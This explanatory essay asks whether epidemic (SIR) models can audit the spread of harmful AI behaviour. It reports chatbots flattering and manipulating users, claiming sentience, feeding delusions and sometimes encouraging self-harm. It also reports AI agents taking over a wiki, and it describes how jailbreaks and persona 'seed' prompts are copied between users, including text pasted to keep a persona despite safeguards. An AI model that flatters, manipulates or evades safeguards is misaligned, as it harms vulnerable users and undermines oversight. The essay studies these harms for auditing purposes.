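# Can epidemic (SIR) models be used to audit how harmful AI behaviour reaches users and how they recover?

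## What is an SIR model, and what would it measure in an AI deployment?

When a company finds that its AI system has behaved harmfully towards some users, it has to say how many people the behaviour reached, whether that number is still growing, and whether the fix worked. Epidemiologists ask similar questions about a disease. Since the 1920s, one of their main tools has been the SIR model, a set of equations that divides a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people and tracks the flow from each group to the next. Using SIR models to audit AI behaviour is still a proposal rather than an established method, and its merits depend heavily on the assumptions behind the equations.

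On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update on April 28. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, but that is only an upper limit on how many encountered the behaviour. It doesn't show how many actually did, how many acted on it, or how many were still acting on it a week later.

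Pressure to account for such episodes has grown since. CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law had required OpenAI to disclose an earlier incident, in which its AI agents turned a German wiki into their own message board. The EU's AI Act, however, does require providers to report serious safety issues.

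### The three equations

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, wanted to know why epidemics stop. One common answer was that the disease runs out of people to infect, another that the germ loses its virulence along the way. Working in Edinburgh, they showed that neither need be true: an epidemic can die out while many susceptible people remain. Their general theory let a patient's infectiousness and chance of recovery change with the time since infection. What people now call the SIR model is the special case in which those two rates stay the same throughout the illness. In today's notation, with a contact rate that may change from day to day, it reads:

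dS/dt = −β(t) × S × I / N

dI/dt = β(t) × S × I / N − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

S, I and R are the numbers of people in each group. People move from S to I to R, and the three numbers always add up to the whole population, N. The term dS/dt is the change in S per day. The contact rate β(t) is the number of new infections that one infected person causes per day when everyone else is susceptible. Multiplying it by I gives the number for all infected people. Multiplying by S/N then lowers that number, because contact with someone who has or has had the disease produces no new case. The recovery rate γ is the share of infected people who leave I per day, so people stay infected for 1/γ days on average. *Identification of a time-varying SIR Model for Covid-19* (Haselein and Eckhard, 2024) uses an average of ten days, so γ is 0.1.

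Kermack and McKendrick worked with population density and did not divide by N, so in their version a denser population gives each person more contacts. In the modern form, each person has the same number of contacts per day however large the population is. The choice matters for an AI product because its user base may grow tenfold in a year. Each user seems unlikely to be in touch with ten times as many others as a result, so the modern form is the safer default.

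The equations give two summary numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the number of new infections that one infected person causes at the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible. The reproduction number at time t, R(t) = β(t)S/(γN), is the same quantity after some of the population has left the susceptible group. (The letter R also denotes the recovered group.) The infected group grows while R(t) is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

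Published values of R(t) do not all follow this definition. *Scenario Analysis of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions on Global COVID-19 Transmissions* (Chen and Qiu, 2020) defines it as β(t)/γ(t), without the factor S/N, and *COVID-19 Risk Estimation using a Time-varying SIR-model* (Kiamari, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) also omits the factor. The difference is negligible early in an outbreak, but later the shorter formula can indicate that the outbreak is growing when it is shrinking. For example, if β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and only 30% of the population is still susceptible, the shorter formula gives 3, while the formula with S/N gives 0.9.

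### One day in numbers

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 950,000 are susceptible, 20,000 are infected and 30,000 have recovered. The transmission rate β is 0.3 per day and the recovery rate γ is 0.1 per day. The 20,000 infected users would cause 0.3 × 20,000 = 6,000 new infections in a day if everyone they reached were susceptible. Because only 95% of users are susceptible, they cause 5,700. On the same day, 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000 people recover, so the infected group grows by 3,700 to 23,700. R(t) is 0.3 × 0.95 / 0.1 = 2.85, which is also the ratio of the day's new cases to its recoveries. If the rates stay the same, there are about 6,700 new cases and 2,370 recoveries the next day.

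These figures help determine what the provider has to report. The behaviour had infected 50,000 users by that morning, counting both the infected and recovered groups, and 55,700 by the next. An individual user might care more about personal risk. Kiamari and colleagues, who built their model with the City of Los Angeles, converted their estimates into a public score that gives a healthy person's chance, out of 10,000, of catching the disease within 24 hours. Here, 5,700 of 950,000 susceptible users become infected in a day, which is a risk of 60 in 10,000.

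If the provider then ships a fix that halves β to 0.15, the day's new cases fall from 5,700 to 2,850. That is still more than the 2,000 recoveries, so the infected group keeps growing. Anyone who watches only the number of currently affected users will conclude that the fix failed, even though it halved transmission. To shrink the infected group, the fix would have had to bring β below about 0.105. With a model that separates β from the case count, an auditor can tell a weak fix from a useless one, which is probably the best reason for auditors to consider such a model.

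### Why the contact rate moves

*Bayesian changepoint detection for epidemic models* (Johnson and Pedersen, 2025) defines the contact rate, β, as the average number of daily contacts multiplied by the probability that a contact passes on the disease. Ten contacts a day with a 3% chance of transmission give a β of 0.3, and so do five contacts with a 6% chance. The SIR equations contain only the product, so case counts cannot separate the two factors.

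Both parts of β changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lockdowns cut the number of contacts, and new variants raised the chance that a contact led to infection. Haselein and Eckhard studied 770 days of the pandemic in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. They argued that a single value of β could not fit such a long period, because people changed their habits, governments intervened and the virus mutated, so they gave each day its own value. Chen and Qiu instead made β(t) depend on when nine countries introduced measures such as lockdowns, mask wearing and school closures. Both teams had to estimate β(t) from reported cases, which is a separate statistical problem.

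For a harmful prompt that circulates among users, the number of contacts would be how often people come across it, and the probability would be how often those people try it and succeed. Forum moderators reduce the contacts by deleting posts, and a provider reduces the probability by training the model to refuse the prompt. If both happen in the same week, β(t) falls, but the provider cannot conclude from that alone that its training caused the fall.

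### Misuse, manipulation and exposure

Harmful prompts of this kind belong to the misuse case, in which a user deliberately makes the system behave harmfully. Users usually do this with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, for instance by asking it to play a character without restrictions or by wrapping the request in a story. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Jailbreaks could therefore plausibly spread from person to person, as one user posts a prompt and another copies it and perhaps posts it elsewhere. The number of communities doesn't measure the rate at which this happens, which β would have to capture.

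In the manipulation case, the system misleads, flatters or pressures a user who did not ask for it. The GPT-4o update is an example. The user is the one harmed, but may never notice and so may never complain. A jailbreaker, however, knows what is happening and has reason to hide it, and the person harmed may never have opened the application. An auditor who put both kinds of user into one infected group would be combining people who have little in common and who are counted from different records.

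In an audit, exposure means contact with the harmful behaviour, whether or not the user takes it up or suffers harm. Someone who scrolls past a jailbreak on Reddit has been exposed. Epidemiologists use the word more narrowly. In the SEIR model, which adds a fourth group, "exposed" people already have the disease but cannot yet pass it on, as Johnson and Pedersen explain. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the four states to working sessions of AI agents instead of human users. Its usage is closer to the wider sense, because an exposed session has received an unsafe piece of another agent's work but has not yet acted on it. Many exposures come to nothing, so an auditor who reports them as infections will make the outbreak look far larger than it is.

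### The assumptions an auditor would inherit

Kermack and McKendrick compared their model's curve with weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906 and found a rough fit. They noted that the calculation treated human plague as a reflection of plague in rats. It assumed that all the rats were equally susceptible and equally likely to catch the disease, that infectiousness, recovery and death rates stayed constant through each rat's illness, and that every rat died or became immune. It also assumed that fleas were so plentiful that the disease spread as if by direct contact. They acknowledged that none of these assumptions "are strictly fulfilled" and warned readers not to deduce the actual values of the constants from the fit. The same warning applies to an auditor whose curve fits a chart of user reports.

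Several of these conditions also apply to an AI deployment. The term S × I / N assumes random mixing, in which people meet "uniformly at random" (*Data-driven prediction and origin identification of epidemics in population networks*), so an infected user is as likely to reach any one user as any other. But members of a jailbreak forum mostly reach each other. The model also requires every user to be in exactly one group at any moment. A laboratory test can usually show whether someone has COVID-19, but no comparable test can classify a user whom a flattering chatbot has half persuaded to leave a job.

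A constant γ also means that recovery times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/γ, as *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* points out. At γ = 0.1 per day, about 37% of infected people are still infected after ten days and 5% after thirty, and someone still infected on day thirty is no more likely to recover by the next day than someone on day one. This is a crude approximation for a disease and may be badly wrong for a jailbreak, since a patch can end everyone's use of a prompt at once.

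The basic model also assumes a closed population, which nobody joins or leaves, and lasting immunity, so that no recovered person falls ill again. *A physics-informed neural network to model COVID-19 infection and hospitalization scenarios* states both assumptions explicitly. But AI services gain and lose users every day, and a user whose jailbreak has stopped working can pick up another. Both assumptions can be relaxed fairly easily. Kermack and McKendrick let new people into the population, by birth or immigration, in their sequel, *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1932). The SIRS model allows for lost immunity by letting recovered people become susceptible again. If a share ω of them does so each day, ω × R is subtracted from the third equation and added to the first. With the 30,000 recovered users of the example and ω = 0.01, 300 people a day would rejoin the susceptible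 group. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), which uses the equations to describe how AI-generated text contaminates the training data of later models, prefers SIRS to plain SIR, though it describes its calibration as illustrative.

The assumption that infection comes only from infected people cannot be repaired in the same way within the model. New cases equal β × S × I / N, so if I starts at zero, no cases ever occur. Kermack and McKendrick had to treat the first cases as the product of some process outside their equations. An SIR model started before any ChatGPT user had encountered the sycophantic update would therefore have predicted no cases at all. Cases occurred because OpenAI sent the update to users, who could be affected without any contact with each other. Epidemiologists call this common-source exposure, as when many guests fall ill from the same dish. Once cases had begun,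 an auditor could still use the daily counts to solve for β(t) and get a plausible number, but it would reflect OpenAI's release schedule rather than transmission between users.

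## Which users count as susceptible, infected and recovered?

A copied jailbreak passes from one person to another, but as far as anyone knows, ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 did not spread between users. An auditor using the SIR equations therefore needs separate definitions of susceptible, infected and recovered users for misuse and for manipulation, and those for manipulation are much harder to apply.

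### Users who copy a jailbreak

In the misuse case, a susceptible user is someone who would use a particular jailbreak but has not yet done so successfully. This excludes most customers, such as someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals and is not at risk of picking up a prompt for writing malware. Counting such people in S distorts the equations. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 20,000 would ever want the jailbreak and 10,000 have already used it. If the model includes every customer, S/N is 0.99 and the outbreak seems to have hardly begun, but S/N is 0.5 if it includes only the interested users. Logs don't record who would be willing to use a jailbreak. Earlier requests that the model refused could serve as a rough substitute, though they miss people who never asked because they expected a refusal.

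A user moves from S to I when the jailbreak first works for them. An auditor could find this in the provider's log as a prompt that closely matches a known jailbreak, followed by an answer that breaks the provider's rules. Both are necessary, because if the model refuses a matching prompt, the user has only been exposed. Copied prompts keep much of their wording, so an auditor may be able to trace one text from account to account, much as geneticists trace a strain of a virus.

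However, someone who uses a jailbreak is infectious only if they pass the text on, which usually happens on Reddit, on Discord or in private messages, outside the provider's logs. Some people may use a jailbreak for months without sharing it, while others may post long lists of prompts they have never tried. The SIR model gives everyone in I the same contact rate, so β would have to average over many users who share nothing and a few who share a lot. That is a crude approximation, but jailbreaks can at least spread from one user to another, as the term S × I / N assumes.

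A user counts as recovered when the misuse ends. In the log, either the user stops sending matching prompts or the model refuses all of them. These patterns mean different things, because in the second case the user is still trying to misuse the model.

### Users whom the model misleads

In the manipulation case, everyone who talks to the affected model is susceptible at first. They become infected when the false belief or harm that the audit covers passes a level the auditor set in advance, for example when a user announces plans to stop taking medication because the chatbot approved of the idea. They recover when the belief or harm falls back below that level.

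Logs can record exposure quite well in this case, since the provider knows which version of the model answered each user and what it wrote. They contain only indirect evidence of infection, such as the user's messages and the length of the sessions. Ratings may even be misleading, because we would expect a user to click the thumbs-up button if the flattery works. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it.

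An infected user in this case may pass nothing on to others. The closest parallel in medicine is a contaminated water pump. In 1854, cholera killed hundreds of people around Broad Street in London, many of whom had drunk from the same public pump. With a common source like this, the number of new cases depends on how many people drink the water and how dirty it is, and hardly at all on how many neighbours are already ill.

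In the case of ChatGPT, the model is the common source of exposure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a single default personality for all of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI controlled when the update reached them and rolled it out over two days. Two days later, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours.

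The dates on which people came to harm are much less clear-cut. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that affected users and their relatives or friends sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Most of the 86 reports that dated the onset placed it between April and September 2025. This would fit a common source that began in April. But more people were also using chatbots by then, and ChatGPT gained a memory across conversations in the same month, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the cause.

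Cholera patients can contaminate the water in turn, and users who enjoyed flattery may have helped shape the model that everyone else received in a somewhat similar way. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and it thought these ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But any such influence passed through the company's training process, so a daily contact rate between users is a poor way to describe it.

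### A false belief without a second user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) showed how a user could become certain of something false through conversation with a chatbot alone. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In the paper's example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out believing there is a 50% chance of it.

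Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. At 50%, she is as likely to express doubt as trust.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports on one of the facts. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whatever report most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, inventing one if neither fact will do. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully.
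4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

With these numbers, a report against vaccines is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (60% against 40%), so each such report multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. The first report raises her belief from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice a doubt in the next round. A sycophantic reply to that doubt raises it to 69%. Once she has heard twelve more reports against vaccines than for them, she is more than 99% sure that they are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues counted as a catastrophic delusional spiral. She reasons correctly except in trusting how the chatbot chooses its reports.

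The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of π, from 0 to 1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), almost no conversations ended in a spiral. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. At that level the reports no longer depend on the facts, so the first opinion the user happens to voice decides the outcome. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. This chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer at every level of π, so flattery does more damage than falsehood alone.

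They then tested two mitigations. When they restricted the chatbot to true reports, spirals became less common but were still more common than under the impartial baseline, even at π = 0.1, because the chatbot can still choose which true fact to report. When the user doubts vaccines, at least one of the two facts supports her view 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random.

The other mitigation was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she tried to infer π from its replies. This made spirals much rarer, but they were still more frequent than the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. With both mitigations, spirals still exceeded the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. When the user was warned, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that could invent reports,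 probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

Chandra and colleagues chose plausible settings rather than estimating them from users, so the simulated rates do not predict rates among ChatGPT users. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) also objects that earlier models of delusional spiralling include one user, one chatbot and no other influence. A sceptical friend might well pull a real user back. Even so, up to half of the simulated users become infected without ever meeting another user, a kind of case the SIR equations leave out.

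### What real conversations contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). They drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time.

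Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and in 37.5% it claimed that the user or their ideas had grand significance. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

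All 19 users had come forward because of harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. An auditor therefore can't use their percentages to estimate how many users enter a spiral, or how often the same flattery occurs in harmless conversations.

Infections are also hard to date from the logs. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. No single message marks when that person moved from S to I. Moore and colleagues say that their codes characterise what happened to these users and should not be used to sort delusional logs from others. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which labels almost the same set of messages, adds that its labels capture what a message contains, not the writer's belief, distress or clinical state. It describes its method as unsuitable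 for screening a population, which is roughly how an audit would use it.

Mehta and colleagues also asked whether the chatbots had influenced the users or merely echoed them. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one with no chatbot effect on the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next messages, but it faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most to keeping a delusion going. These results show which messages tend to follow which, and no experiment established the cause. They do suggest that some of what an auditor would call infection persists in the text of the conversation as well as in the user.

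### Four things called recovery

A provider could count users as recovered when it patches the model, when it closes their accounts, when they stop the behaviour, or when their beliefs and wellbeing return to what they were before. These events can be months apart, and each gives a different recovery rate γ.

Suppose 10,000 users are affected on the same day and each kind of recovery happens at a constant rate. In the table below, the time for the patch is roughly how long the GPT-4o update was live. The time for beliefs and wellbeing comes from Morrin and colleagues, who found that symptoms lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a duration. If recovery times are exponentially distributed, that median implies a mean of about 173 days. The other two times are invented for illustration.

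| Recovery means that | Average time | γ per day | Still infected after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| the provider has patched the model | 5 days | 0.2 | 25 |
| the provider has closed the account | 20 days | 0.05 | 2,200 |
| the user has stopped | 40 days | 0.025 | 4,700 |
| belief or wellbeing has returned | 173 days | 0.006 | 8,400 |

On these figures, a provider could announce after a month that almost everyone had recovered while most of the affected users were still unwell.

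In the misuse case, the choice also changes the reproduction number. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ, so R0 equals 1 + (growth rate / γ). If two auditors look at the same case curve, with infections growing at 0.1 per day, one who uses a γ of 0.2 will report an R0 of 1.5, while one who uses 0.05 will report 3. They will therefore disagree about whether the provider needs to prevent a third or two thirds of transmissions to stop the growth.

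Of the four events, a patch is the easiest to date and probably the least informative about users. Removing the handle of the Broad Street pump in 1854 kept people from drinking the water but cured nobody who was already ill. Similarly, a patch would not immediately correct the beliefs of even the perfectly rational user modelled by Chandra and colleagues. They did not simulate a patch, but its effect can be calculated from their settings. Suppose the chatbot becomes impartial just after a user passes 99% certainty that vaccines are dangerous. Six in ten of its reports then support the truth and four in ten support the false belief, a net gain of one report for the truth every five rounds. She needs a net gain of twelve to get back to 50%, which takes 60 more rounds on average. If she stops talking to the chatbot and hears nothing from anyone else, she stays at 99%.

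Real users can also carry the old behaviour into new conversations. Some participants in the study by Moore and colleagues devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions. One asked the chatbot for a text that would maintain its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into several new conversations. A newer model does not necessarily remove the source either. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested contemporary chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

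An auditor learns even less about the person from a closed account. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her for problematic use of ChatGPT, but she had a second account, which the company discovered only after police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). An audit that counted accounts would have recorded her as two users, one recovered and one new and susceptible.

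Users may stop chatting for many reasons. They may have lost interest or moved to another company's chatbot. One of the 19 participants in the chat-log study died by suicide, as did the people described in four of the reports to the Human Line Project. Epidemiologists sometimes read the R in SIR as "removed", so that it can include the dead. An auditor who reports R as "recovered" cannot include users just because they stopped chatting.

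Only a return to earlier beliefs or wellbeing is recovery in the ordinary sense, and a provider can't see that in a log. It is hard to judge even from detailed accounts. When pairs of raters assessed the 185 reports for Morrin and colleagues, their agreement on whether someone had recovered had a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found recovery in 8 reports and continuing symptoms in 30. Dividing 8 by 185 doesn't give a recovery rate, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about recovery.

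Recovery may not last. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, while using GPT-4o, that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her delusions resolved after a week in hospital on antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, even though ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". By then she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant and lost sleep while travelling, and the psychiatrists thought the chatbot had done little to encourage the second episode. An SIRS model could represent her return to the susceptible group, but it would not show which of these changes caused the relapse.

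### Yes or no for a harm that comes in degrees

A yes/no state is a reasonable simplification for misuse, which usually has a clearer boundary than manipulation. A jailbreak either produced a forbidden answer or it didn't, and an auditor can record separately how dangerous the answer was.

Users were often already unwell before a chatbot affected them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of one American medical centre and found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. If users can only be marked as infected or not, counting those 18 as infected from the start hides the chatbot's effect, while counting them as susceptible attributes their whole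 illness to it.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, criticise the idea that psychosis is either present or absent, because clinicians have to judge it against a person's social and cultural background. They also warn against treating odd beliefs or love for a chatbot as illness. But they think psychosis differs in kind from ordinary worry or sleeplessness, so their argument does not support placing every user on a single continuous scale.

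Some theoretical work makes it more plausible to sort users into two states. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user's opinion as able to switch between two stable positions, one of them delusional. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, many simulated users moved quickly towards near-certainty in one direction or the other. If real users do the same, few will be near the boundary between the states at any moment, so its exact position will matter little. Nobody has yet shown this pattern in a large group of real users.

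Until someone does, the choice of cut-off can change the count considerably. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, which applies SIR to AI-generated training data, counts a body of data as infected once its share of synthetic content passes a threshold, and treats "recovered" as a bookkeeping label for data that has fallen below the threshold again. An auditor could classify users the same way, but would have to justify the threshold. In the vaccine example, a user passes 90% certainty after a net six misleading reports and 99% after a net twelve. Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 90% would therefore add users to I, and others would enter it earlier, even if the chatbot had not changed.

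A single infected group may also mix people who recover in different ways. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and distinguished users caught up in role-play, in companionship with a chatbot and in an endless search for information. The three groups differed in which recovery strategies they found helpful. For manipulation, it would therefore be safer to give each type of harm its own infected group and its own γ. It would also be safer to publish the counts at more than one cut-off, so that readers can check whether a reported fall in cases depends on the auditor's choice of cut-off.

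## Does harmful AI behaviour pass from one user or AI agent to another?

The contact rate β is meaningful only if existing cases cause new ones. For jailbreaks, people would have to pick up working prompts from each other and then use them. AI agents carry out tasks with software tools and often exchange messages or files. For them, one agent's output would have to change what another agent does. Researchers have measured both effects, but mainly in a game for people and in simulations for agents.

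### Players who copied the attacks that beat them

In Tensor Trust, an online game released in 2023, each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model. Players try to break into each other's accounts by submitting text meant to make the model grant access. Account owners can read the full text of every attack on their account and see whether it worked and how much money it took. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses these records to examine whether players who receive an attack go on to use it against someone else.

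Their data contain 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, of which 415,644 were attacks on other players and the rest were tests. Active players both receive and send more attacks, so a simple count of copied texts would have been misleading. The researchers therefore compared each attack a player received with up to five texts that other players were using at about the same time. These texts had been sent to accounts with similar balances and the same language model, but had never reached that player. Because each comparison is between texts for one player at one moment, the player's level of activity doesn't distort it.

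When an attack beat a player, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the matched texts. For all received attacks, including the many that failed, the figure was 1.45%. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within the first day, so an auditor who counted cases weekly could easily merge several rounds of copying into one.

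Victims used the attacker's other texts no more often than the matched texts, with a difference of 0.01 percentage points. If attackers and victims belonged to the same circles and shared tricks outside the game, we would expect victims to take up those other texts too. That explanation is therefore unlikely, though the attacker might still have shared that one attack elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe their results as associations, because nobody assigned the attacks at random and the records do not show whether a player opened the entry.

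The players mostly copied attacks that had worked. In some attacks, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, which the game scores as a failure. A research assistant who did not know the study's questions judged that 98% of a sample of these replies granted access at least partly. Players reused only 1.0% of these near-misses, compared with 0.72% of ordinary failures, and the two rates did not differ significantly after adjustment. This fits a wider theory that people copy successful behaviour. If jailbreak users do the same, a patch that makes a prompt fail would also remove most of the reason to copy it, reducing β as well as the harm done by existing users.

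However, after receiving a near-miss, players were 2.2 percentage points more likely than after an ordinary failure to use a different but closely related text. The increase after a successful attack was only slightly larger, at 2.6 points. An auditor who searches logs only for exact copies would miss this effect.

### Who copied, and how far the texts travelled

Receiving an attack rarely turned a player into an attacker. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 77 had received an attack before their first one, and only six began with a text they had received. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, a successful attack was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to lead to reuse than a failed one. The difference was 17.4 points among those who had made at least 50 attacks that week. The attacks players received affected which text they used next, but apparently not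 whether they attacked at all.

In SIR terms, this suggests that the susceptible group was mostly people who were already misusing the system in some other way. An audit that follows one jailbreak would record each of them as a new infection, although the total number of people misusing the system might not have changed. Publishing both the number of new infections and that total would be useful.

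Copying still contributed to the attackers' success. Texts that attackers had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks that Chen and colleagues could classify, but 23.2% of the successful hijacks (attacks that made the model grant access directly). These received texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. We would expect this if players mostly pass on texts that have already worked.

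Some texts passed through several people, and the longest chain ran through seven successive targets. In 3,896 cases, a player received a text and later used it. In 18% of these, the sender had also received the text from someone else. The 3,896 adoptions therefore led to about 700 more, which gives a rough reproduction number of 0.18. On average, chains of copying died out quickly, and the supply of texts depended on players who invented them or found them elsewhere. The reproduction number is an average over eight months and leaves out any copying outside the game, so a particular text could still have had a number above 1 for a short time.

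Many players also learned to defend themselves. When owners of hijacked accounts returned within a week, they changed their defence in 78% of cases and used the attack on someone else in 45%. After a change of defence, the success rate of attacks of the same type against that account fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other accounts. A hijacking could therefore make a player's account less vulnerable and also make the player a source of further attacks, a combination that an SIR model with one state per player can't represent.

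### From players to ordinary users

Tensor Trust permitted attacks and rewarded successful ones, and its players had chosen to play a game about attacking AI. It also gave every victim a copy of the attack and proof that it worked. Users of commercial chatbots rarely receive each other's jailbreaks this way. If they want one, they have to look for it, usually rely on other people's claims that it works, and risk losing their accounts by trying it. The 10.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would copy a jailbreak they came across. It also comes from attacks on 2023 models.

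The study does show that people copy working attacks word for word, and that complete logs can reveal who had a text first. Chatbot providers rarely have such logs. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xinyue Shen and others of human-written jailbreaks on discussion platforms. Such collections, like the 131 communities mentioned earlier, mainly describe the supply of jailbreaks rather than how often people copy them.

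### Personas that users spread by posting prompts

Jailbreak users want the model to misbehave, but some reports describe people who spread a form of manipulation, often believing they were helping the AI. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and found a recurring pattern in which a user becomes convinced that a chatbot has "awakened" as a particular persona and begins to post on its behalf. The posts often include "seeds", which are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with a seed. When she tried a few seeds with ChatGPT 5, they produced a persona of this kind about half the time.

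If this account is right, a user whom the model has misled can pass the problem on to another user, so the comparison with a contaminated water pump, which infects each person directly, does not always fit manipulation. The success rate in Lopez's trials would be one part of β. Another part is the chance that someone who reads a seed pastes it into a chatbot, which nobody has measured and which is probably small. A persona appearing on the screen counts as an infection here only if the user comes to believe something false or suffers harm. Lopez thought many of the cases were fairly benign, though in her view most involved harm short of psychosis.

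Her own evidence also suggests a common source. GPT-4o had started the vast majority of the cases she came across. She found almost none before January 2025, then a sharp rise at the beginning of April, shortly after an update to the model on March 27. The main themes seemed to have arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find that others had published "their" insights. Similar posts are therefore not enough to show that one user infected another.

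Experiments with AI agents show how such similarities could arise. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote messages and revised them repeatedly until they spread well among agents. The messages were about quite different subjects, but many ended up with the same vocabulary of consciousness, resonance, mirrors and echoes. The paper suggests that models may associate these ideas with the spread of an ideology. If two users' chatbots both talk about resonance, this is therefore weak evidence that the users have been in contact. A long passage in identical wording would be much stronger evidence.

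Lopez reported that the phenomenon subsided noticeably from August 2025, and thought this was probably because OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7. A commenter on a later essay argued that new cases had stopped appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone, so the cause must have been the model's training and not a persona that could move between models. The timing is not that clear, because OpenAI brought the model back within days and Lopez still found some new cases afterwards. But if users had been the main route of transmission, the seeds should have kept working on other models and producing a steady flow of cases.

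Another commenter objected to the comparison with parasites because people who believe that a chatbot is a suffering mind might post its messages out of ordinary, if mistaken, kindness. An SIR model can count their posts whatever their motives. But as the commenter pointed out, a theory that leaves out why people choose to spread a text cannot predict how fast it will spread. The transmission rate, β, would then be fitted to past cases and be of little use for predicting what happens when the text or the audience changes.

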